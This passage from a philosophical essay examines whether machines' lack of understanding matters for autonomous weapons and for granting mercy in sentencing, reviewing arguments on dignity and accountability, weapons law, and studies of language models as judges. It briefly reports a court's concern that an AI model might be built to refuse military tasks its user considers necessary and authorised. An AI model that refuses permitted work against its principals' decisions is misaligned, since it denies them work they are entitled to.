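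The story shows why it can matter that someone sees the person he is about to kill, but most killing in modern war isn't like this. A gunner twenty kilometres away cannot see Anton's trousers and may be thinking about something else entirely. If dignity entitled Anton to recognition at the moment of the attack, artillery would violate his dignity too, and neither Heyns nor Sparrow wants to ban artillery.

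The gunner, unlike the drone, is capable of recognising what a life is, but it is hard to see how this helps Anton if the gunner doesn't use that capacity. One could say instead that the recognition comes from the officer, who ordered the bombardment after considering whether the danger to the town justified killing the men on the road, but the drone's commander can consider that too.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the commander's means of killing, the argument depends on conventions about what counts as respect. Skerker and colleagues add that a robot could break the relationship between the commander and Anton only if it were a full moral agent. A full moral agent could itself recognise Anton as a person, so the objection would no longer apply.

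That may be slightly unfair to Sparrow, because something could fall between a tool and a moral agent. A handler who sets dogs on a fugitive is responsible for what happens, but we may still feel that being hunted by dogs is more degrading than being hunted by people. Perhaps Sparrow can say the same about drones. But this feeling seems to depend on what setting dogs on someone has come to mean in our history. The disrespect would be real, as it is when someone spits on a grave, but it might fade if people came to see autonomous weapons as ordinary.

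Sparrow also classes autonomous weapons with means of warfare that are evil in themselves. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he rejects the idea that evil means are simply weapons that cannot spare civilians, because an army can use even mines lawfully, in marked and fenced fields. The evil must then lie elsewhere, such as in a failure to acknowledge the target's humanity. Skerker and colleagues reply that poison gas and napalm count as evil means because they cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Their reply convincingly distinguishes autonomous weapons from gas and napalm, but it doesn't prove that only needless suffering can make a weapon evil.

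Skerker and colleagues then offer their own argument, which depends on understanding more directly than any other in this debate. They suggest that soldiers on both sides are parties to something like a contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by the others. But soldiers give up this right only to beings that can reason about whether to attack and that understand the value of human life. A machine cannot understand that value, they say, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A commander therefore cannot transfer her permission to kill Anton to a drone. If she sends the drone anyway, she breaks the contract and disrespects him.

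This argument seems to explain why many soldiers find such weapons repugnant, which is its main purpose, but it works less well as a justification. Anton is a conscript, and Skerker and colleagues explicitly leave aside why conscripts should be bound by the contract. It is also unclear whether soldiers would insist on this term. If drones were less likely than angry men to shoot the wounded, Anton might well prefer to face drones. And nobody thinks that a gunner transfers his permission to the shell, so the argument must first show that a drone is more than an elaborate shell, which Robillard would deny.

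### Somebody to answer for the death

Suppose Anton's mother wants to know who killed her son, and to hold that person to account if the killing was wrong. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn make this difficult. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, and the makers and users of a learning machine may be able to do neither. He called the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. His argument, slightly shortened from the version that Skerker and colleagues give, is this:

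1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, we cannot justly hold its programmers or its commander responsible.
3. We cannot justly hold the weapon responsible either.
4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Purves and Jenkins object that if the weapon never made a mistake, it would hardly matter that nobody could take the blame for one. Sparrow can answer that his first premise covers every death, including lawful ones. Even if Anton was a legitimate target, his mother could reasonably expect that somebody had judged that he was and would defend that judgement.

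The second premise is the weak point. In *Can Machines Become Moral?* (Big Questions Online), the philosopher Don Howard says assigning responsibility is straightforward in principle. Depending on the details, we can hold the designer, manufacturer, owner or user responsible, much as courts already do when a product injures someone. He mentions that Volvo promised to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving its cars while they drive themselves. An army could similarly require a named officer to answer for everything a drone does on a mission.

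Sparrow would say that this is unfair to the officer. If a drone with an excellent record attacks a wedding for reasons that nobody could have foreseen, punishing her would make her a scapegoat. She shouldn't be punished in that case, but she can still be obliged to explain why she used the drone, help find out what went wrong and withdraw the others. The government can compensate the families. If she had reason to doubt that the drone was predictable, she was reckless to release it and deserves blame too. In rare cases, innocent people will die even though everyone took proper care. This also happens when shells malfunction, and we don't conclude that armies may never use shells.

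Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason for accepting the third premise. In 2021, she argued that algorithms are not moral agents because they are not sentient, meaning they feel nothing. She compares them to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She thinks nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without having felt pain. She also argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

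A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we would still blame one of them for breaking somebody's arm. Véliz can answer that they have suffered in other ways and can work out the rest. This is fair, but it means no human example can test her claim about beings that have never felt anything. Critics may also say that a machine has all the accountability we need if it responds to criticism as a responsible person would, by acknowledging its error and changing its conduct. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that because military robots will sometimes err, engineers should build them to interpret and respond to human blame. This would help prevent further mistakes, but it is less clear that it would satisfy Anton's mother, who might reasonably see it as only a repair to the drone.

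Véliz concludes that algorithms are not moral agents. Rifles aren't either, so her conclusion doesn't settle what people may do with algorithms. Her argument makes it important that some human is accountable, but it leads to a ban only if no human can be.

The demand for accountability, unlike Véliz's view, does not depend on what the machine understands. Suppose the drone grasped what Anton's death would mean better than most officers do, and could explain to his mother exactly why it attacked. Punishing it would still be pointless if it felt nothing, and dismissing it would achieve little if the army could load a copy of its program into another drone the next morning. His mother would have nobody to hold to account unless an officer answered for the attack. The gunner's shell understands nothing, but it leaves no gap in accountability because the gunner and his officers are responsible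 for it. Pope Leo's worry in October about injured people facing "a faceless entity" is also about accountability. Sparrow allows that the gap would close if a robot became a full moral agent, but that would take more than understanding.

### How many lives each argument would let count

Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed giving a weapon the laws of war and the rules of its mission as constraints, with a component that blocks any attack that would violate them. The weapon would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also would not attack out of revenge. Arkin claimed only that such a weapon could behave better than the average soldier, not that it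 would be perfect.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. Howard, who defends Arkin in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, calls the number of admitted war crimes staggering. The survey is good evidence that the human standard is low, as it is among relatives who predict patients' wishes, but it is no evidence that machines would do better.

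Arkin's method may also not be enough. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, as Howard himself says. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Dombrovszki regards applying this rule as a computational task, at which machines are better than people. But a computer may be able to estimate how many people a blast will kill and still be unable to judge how many deaths the destruction of a bridge is worth. That is a moral judgement, and language models, at least, are better at listing moral considerations than at weighing them.

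Still, the three arguments were supposed to hold even if the machine performed well, so we should ask what they imply if Arkin is right. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks that each kill one person, the soldier would wrongly kill 200 people and the machine 50, so using the machine would spare 150 people.

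Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would count all 150 lives. They treat their objection as one consideration among others and accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it, though they don't say how large. But the people owed the right reasons are soldiers like Anton, while many of the 150 would be villagers who live beside the road. It would be hard to tell the villagers that their children had to run a greater risk so that somebody could kill Anton for better reasons. The objection therefore seems able to decide only cases in which soldiers and machines do about equally well.

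On the strictest view of dignity, none of the 150 lives would count. Heyns said that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify it. This is the only one of the three arguments that would support a permanent and unconditional ban. But it implies that the ban would still be right if the machine spared 150,000 people instead of 150, which few people would believe. A more moderate defender could say that dignity outweighs a limited number of lives. If respect depends on convention, as in the weaker version of Sparrow's argument, even a fairly small number of lives might outweigh it.

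Taken literally, Sparrow's responsibility argument also gives no weight to the lives a machine might save until somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, and then it gives them full weight. An army could therefore meet this objection by changing its rules about who is responsible, without improving the machine. That makes the argument less absolute than the one from dignity, but it is easier to defend and more useful to lawmakers.

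*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that people who want a ban have a substantial burden of proof, because they are asking governments to give up a potentially transformative technology. It also argues that their principled objections rest on dubious premises, which seems right about several of the premises above. But Arkin's supporters also need to prove their factual claim that machines will spare civilians, and at present outsiders can rarely check it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) defends continued development and describes supervised weapons, which a person can stop. Supervision would help only if that person had time to understand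 what the weapon was about to do.

### Law and policy in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

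*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether powerful armies will accept limits, and it would probably continue even if philosophers settled every question about machine understanding.

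Those who want limits on autonomous weapons give several reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses that users may be unable to predict or limit what such a weapon does. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Unpredictability alone wouldn't explain why a perfectly predictable weapon of that kind should be illegal, so the ban makes more sense if killing people by machine is objectionable in itself. The UN human rights office, according to A News, is concerned about accountability and whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

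Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has made the connection with understanding most explicitly. It said on its website in 2015 that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crosses a fundamental moral line, and that machines lack human judgement and cannot understand context. It inferred from this that they would fail to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge whether an attack was proportionate. This inference is the reliability defence again, because it treats understanding as important only for preventing errors. Paragraph 198 of Leo's encyclical does not depend on it, since he says that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation.

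A US Department of Defense directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require anybody to approve each attack. It also requires realistic testing and review by senior officials, and makes those who authorise or operate the weapons responsible for using them lawfully. The testing is meant to address reliability, while assigning responsibility addresses accountability. The requirement for human judgement seems closer to a requirement for understanding, but the word "appropriate" leaves open whether a commander must judge each target or only whether to send the drone.

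In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought the issue into court. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic insisted on keeping safeguards against using its models in autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic did not object to all military use, and The Week cites a March report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

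Courts have so far ruled differently under different laws. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found the designation "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

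Neither side's case about weapons depends on whether Claude understands killing. Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so its objection could lapse if they became reliable enough. The Pentagon argues that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. That argument would be no stronger or weaker if Claude understood the value of a life perfectly and refused to fire for that reason.

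## Whether mercy in sentencing can be delegated

A hospital can sometimes find out whether a patient wanted the treatment he got, and an army can count the civilians its drones have killed. A decision about mercy is much harder to check, because a person who refuses to show mercy may have done nothing wrong.

Frank, an imaginary shopkeeper, set fire to his own shop for the insurance money, and a firefighter died when the roof fell in. A judge sent him to prison for thirty years. Nobody, including Frank, thought this was more than he deserved. He has now served twenty-two years and has spent the last nine looking after dying men in the prison hospice. His daughter, who was six when he was arrested, is seriously ill and may have a year to live. Frank has asked the governor of his state, who has the power to shorten sentences, to let him go home.

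### Mercy and equity

The Roman philosopher Seneca described mercy as imposing less punishment than one deservedly could. Tasioulas (2003) builds on this description in *Mercy*, defining mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than justice alone would require. Mercy therefore presupposes that the full punishment would be just, so a judge who frees an innocent man is not being merciful.

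Equity is an older idea and is easy to mistake for mercy. Aristotle pointed out that laws are general and cannot foresee every case, so judges sometimes have to correct them. A law might punish wounding someone with an iron object, and a man who strikes another while wearing a ring would technically break it. Or suppose Frank's state adds ten years for burning a building where people live, and his shop counted as one only because of an empty flat upstairs. A judge who left out the ten years would be showing equity rather than mercy, because Frank didn't deserve them.

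Nussbaum (1993) brings the two ideas closer together in *Equity and Mercy*. She thinks a judge who looks closely at how someone came to do wrong, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will often become gentler. Critics reply that the judge could look just as closely at the other people in the case. A judge who learned as much about the firefighter's widow as about Frank might become harsher. Close attention also often shows that the offender was less to blame than he seemed, and a shorter sentence is then a matter of equity. Frank's petition is different because he offers no excuse for the fire.

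### Why there is no correct answer to train toward

This difference affects what a machine could learn. Lawyers can argue about whether a law against iron weapons was meant to cover a ring, and one side can be right. But no law requires the governor to release Frank, and if she refuses, he cannot show that she made a mistake. Developers training a system to grant mercy would therefore have to decide for themselves what to reward.

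The philosopher Ross Harrison argued that a state should not show mercy, because mercy means treating identical cases differently without justification. Tasioulas answers that mercy has grounds that recur from case to case, such as sincere repentance or a severely deprived childhood, and that these are reasons for leniency even though justice does not demand it. Such reasons may oblige an official to be lenient or only permit it. If they only permit it, two governors could reach opposite decisions about Frank and both act properly.

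A system could learn to recognise the usual grounds for mercy, and some decisions would be plainly wrong, such as refusing Frank mercy because of his race. But when there are good reasons to release someone and no obligation to do so, there may be no correct answer to train the system to give.

Past decisions are a poor guide to mercy. Tasioulas notes that officials have shown "mercy" in return for bribes, to empty crowded prisons and to supply workers to distant colonies. The historian Douglas Hay argued that the ruling class in eighteenth-century England made many crimes punishable by death and then used pardons to keep the poor frightened and grateful. A system trained on those pardons would probably learn to favor defendants who knew a landowner.

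Developers could instead ask people to judge sample petitions, but the results would depend on what people were asked. Innovation Origins describes MIT research on models that judge whether somebody has broken a rule. Models trained on people's factual descriptions of cases judged more harshly than people did. Labels for training such a model should come from people asked directly whether the rule was broken. Similarly, asking people whether a petitioner's letter makes excuses is different from asking them whether to refuse him.

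Even when asked the right question, people will disagree. If 60 out of 100 people would release Frank, a system could follow the majority and release everyone like him, or it could release six in ten at random. Following the majority treats like cases alike, which Harrison would prefer. But it turns mercy into a fixed reduction in sentence, and prisoners who qualify might reasonably come to think they are owed it.

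### Whether a machine's leniency would be mercy

Suppose the state gives the decision to an AI system anyway, and the system orders Frank's release. Some people would say that this could not be mercy, because the system lacks standing:

1. Only someone entitled to punish a wrongdoer, or to have a say in his punishment, can show him mercy.
2. An AI system is not entitled to punish anyone.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot show mercy.

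Tasioulas accepts the first premise, and it seems right. If a clerk's typing error released Frank eight years early, he would be lucky, but nobody would have shown him mercy. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the power to pardon, unlike a victim's standing to forgive, comes from a constitution or a statute. A legislature could presumably give that power to an AI system, much as a bank lets its software cancel debts in the bank's name. A good objection is that only somebody who answers to the public should use the public's power to punish, but this concerns accountability and would apply equally to a machine that understood mercy perfectly.

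A better argument concerns motive. For Tasioulas, leniency counts as mercy only if it comes mainly from concern for the wrongdoer's plight. A system that does not care about Frank could not release him out of concern, however well it recognised the grounds for release. But a governor who released Frank to win votes would not be merciful in this sense either, and her order would still be valid. So the argument may show that a machine cannot be merciful, but not that its releasing Frank would be wrong.

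Frank might not care whether the decision-maker felt anything for him. He wants to see his daughter, and he would hardly refuse release on those grounds. If mercy is meant to relieve the prisoner's suffering, it seems odd to require a feeling that makes no difference to that suffering.

Defenders of human mercy can reply that punishment also expresses condemnation. A man in quarantine may lose as much freedom as a prisoner, but nobody is condemning him. If the community condemns what Frank did by sentencing him, then it also tells him something by shortening his sentence. It tells him, roughly, that the fire was as terrible as ever and that it will not insist he serve the remaining eight years. Frank may want to hear this from someone who could have refused. The firefighter's widow may also want someone to tell her that Frank's release does not make her husband's death matter less.

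These messages matter, but probably less than years of a person's life. If Frank had to choose between an automated release today and the governor's pardon in four years, he would surely go home today. The reply is stronger when the petition is refused. Since nobody owes Frank mercy, he cannot complain that a refusal was unjust. But he can reasonably ask that someone with the power to say yes consider his petition first, and he would not get even that if a machine turned him down.

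Sometimes people can show mercy and leave a machine to carry it out. A legislature might release every prisoner over seventy who has served twenty years, and a computer could find their names in the records. The mercy would be the legislature's, because the law would leave the computer nothing to decide. But a general rule like this would not help Frank, who is in his fifties and whose case depends on the hospice and his daughter.

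### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested whether a language model decides cases as human judges do. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and published in 2016, giving the same materials to GPT-4o. Each judge had considered an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. There were four versions of the case, because the defendant was described either sympathetically or unsympathetically and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

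| Decider | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Weak | Strong |
| Law students | Strong | Weak or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Weak or none |

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

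The appeal was about whether the lower court had decided correctly, not how severely to punish the defendant, so the result does not show that the judges had mercy and the machine had none. Two defendants who did the same thing under the same law should not get different rulings because one has a more appealing life story. In this case, the result seems to count slightly against the judges.

Posner and Saran disagree. They consider judges' readiness to depart from rules a strength, because following a rule can produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and that few people would rather have students as judges. This second argument is weak, because experienced people can be better at a job overall but worse at one part of it. Experienced drivers, for example, are safer than learners but may check their mirrors less often.

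A judge can also notice that a result is harsh and still follow the law. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, a 2025 conversation about the experiment, Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, says that she follows binding precedent even when she dislikes the result. She may add a footnote saying so, or urge the higher court to reconsider. An experiment that recorded only how she ruled would not show that she disagreed.

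The same behaviour would count against the model in sentencing. The law often tells judges to consider an offender's character and history, and a governor considering clemency may take almost anything into account. A system that read about the hospice and called it legally irrelevant would have misunderstood what Frank was asking for. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Posner and Saran did not ask it to sentence anyone or to consider a plea for mercy. There is also evidence that emotional details can shift models' moral verdicts, so GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy may depend a great deal on the task.

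University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This is an impressive result, but it is about following rules, and mercy becomes a question only after the rules have been applied. Posner himself would rather have a person than a language model decide cases that could go either way, because others can then argue with that person about the result.

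Human mercy can be arbitrary too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study in which favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on, then recovered after the judges had eaten. Critics say the order of the cases was not random, so hunger may explain less than it seems to. Still, if Frank's chances depended even slightly on when the judges had last eaten, that would not be a kind of human judgement worth protecting.

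### How fair people think machine judges are

Some people object to machine judges because defendants would not feel heard. An article in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute and cannot give people that feeling. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how much feeling heard matters to the public.

In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read about a man called John, who lost his case before either a human or an algorithm. Depending on the version, John wanted a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence. In the sentencing version, he had robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack. He argued that he had not meant to kill her, but received the maximum of fifteen years. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Across all three versions, the average rating was 0.466 points lower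 for the algorithm. In the sentencing version, the human judge scored about 5.0 and the algorithm about 4.4. The gap was not significantly larger for sentencing than for the camera refund, although much more was at stake.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.578 points between the human judge and the algorithm. Giving John a hearing raised the rating by 0.287 points on average, and making the decision easy to follow raised it by 0.295. People rated an algorithm that did both about as highly as a human judge who did neither.

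Chen and colleagues also estimated what led people to consider the algorithm less fair. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0 per cent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2.0 per cent. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that the public's unease comes more from doubts about the algorithm's reliability than from doubts about its understanding.

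It is unclear whether this extends to mercy. The percentages come from the bail story, where a judge predicts whether John will run away or commit another crime, so it makes sense to ask how often the judge is right, but nobody can say how often a governor is right to show mercy. The participants also rated how a stranger was treated, and John might have felt differently.

A human signature seems to reassure people almost by itself. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two more experiments, with 7,651 participants, in which a human judge sometimes reviewed an algorithm's recommendation before deciding. The review removed the fairness gap even when the judge hardly looked at the recommendation, though only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.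 Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, similarly found that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone. If the governor in Frank's case signed whatever a system recommended, most people would probably think Frank had been treated fairly, although nobody had really considered his case.

### Risk scores and court rules

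American courts have used algorithms in sentencing for years, but mainly to estimate risk. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the trial judge referred to a score from a program called COMPAS that rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because COMPAS's developer kept its method secret. The court held that using the score did not violate his right to due process, provided that it did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about its limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

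It is unclear how much such scores change judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and machine* and found that the scores had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is somewhat reassuring if you fear that judges simply obey the machine, as doctors sometimes seem to. A score also has little to do with mercy. If the governor released Frank only because he was unlikely to commit arson again, that would be sensible, but her reason would be public safety, not concern for Frank.

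Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act exempts minor administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, though these duties have not yet taken effect. It also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The rules for courts refer to judicial authorities, so it is uncertain whether they would cover a president who grants pardons.

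Guidance for judges has mostly taken the same position. In England and Wales, it makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own names, whether or not they used AI. According to Norton and Rapoport, American guidelines from 2025 warn that relying too heavily on AI may undermine the human judgement central to a judge's work. Norton adds that a judge who consults a chatbot may be influenced by information that neither side has had a chance to answer.

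A Washington Post article quoted in Althouse's *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent of judges in one survey had used AI in their work. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses it to compile chronologies of events and calls it an extra set of eyes.

### One petition from start to finish

Suppose Frank's file runs to 900 pages, including the trial transcript, his prison record and letters from the hospice. A system could build a chronology, check his claim that he has not broken a prison rule since 2011, and find earlier petitions like his. It could also estimate the risk of releasing him, write the best case for and against doing so, and point out that nobody has asked the firefighter's widow what she thinks.

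Models are probably already good enough for some of this. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for a Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97 per cent accurate at extracting details such as dates and parties, but all three models did badly at the legal analysis. Their rulings sometimes looked professional to non-experts. One judge said AI could help with mechanical work, but "what it must never do is decide for us". The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may analyse the law better.

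Preparing the file still involves judgement, because somebody has to choose what goes into the summary. Suppose a nurse wrote that Frank sat up for three nights with a dying man who had informed on him years before. A system might summarise her letter as "positive conduct in hospice role", which is accurate but leaves out the part most likely to move the governor. The governor should therefore read the letters herself, and Frank's lawyer should see the summary and be able to correct it.

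Sorting the petitions is riskier than summarising them. If 3,000 prisoners apply, a governor who spends twenty minutes on each petition will need 1,000 hours, or twenty-five working weeks. If a system chose fifty petitions for her to read, it would in effect refuse the other 2,950. Governors already rely on staff to do this sorting, so the system would be replacing people who can be moved by a letter that fits none of the usual grounds for mercy. A reasonable compromise would let the system recommend petitions to the governor but never reject one, and leave people to read the rest.

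Finally, the governor has to decide whether to make Frank serve the eight more years he deserves. She can learn from the system that he has probably changed and that his daughter is probably dying, but neither fact obliges her to release him. If she releases him, she should be able to tell the firefighter's widow that the choice was her own and explain it. If she refuses, she should write to Frank herself.
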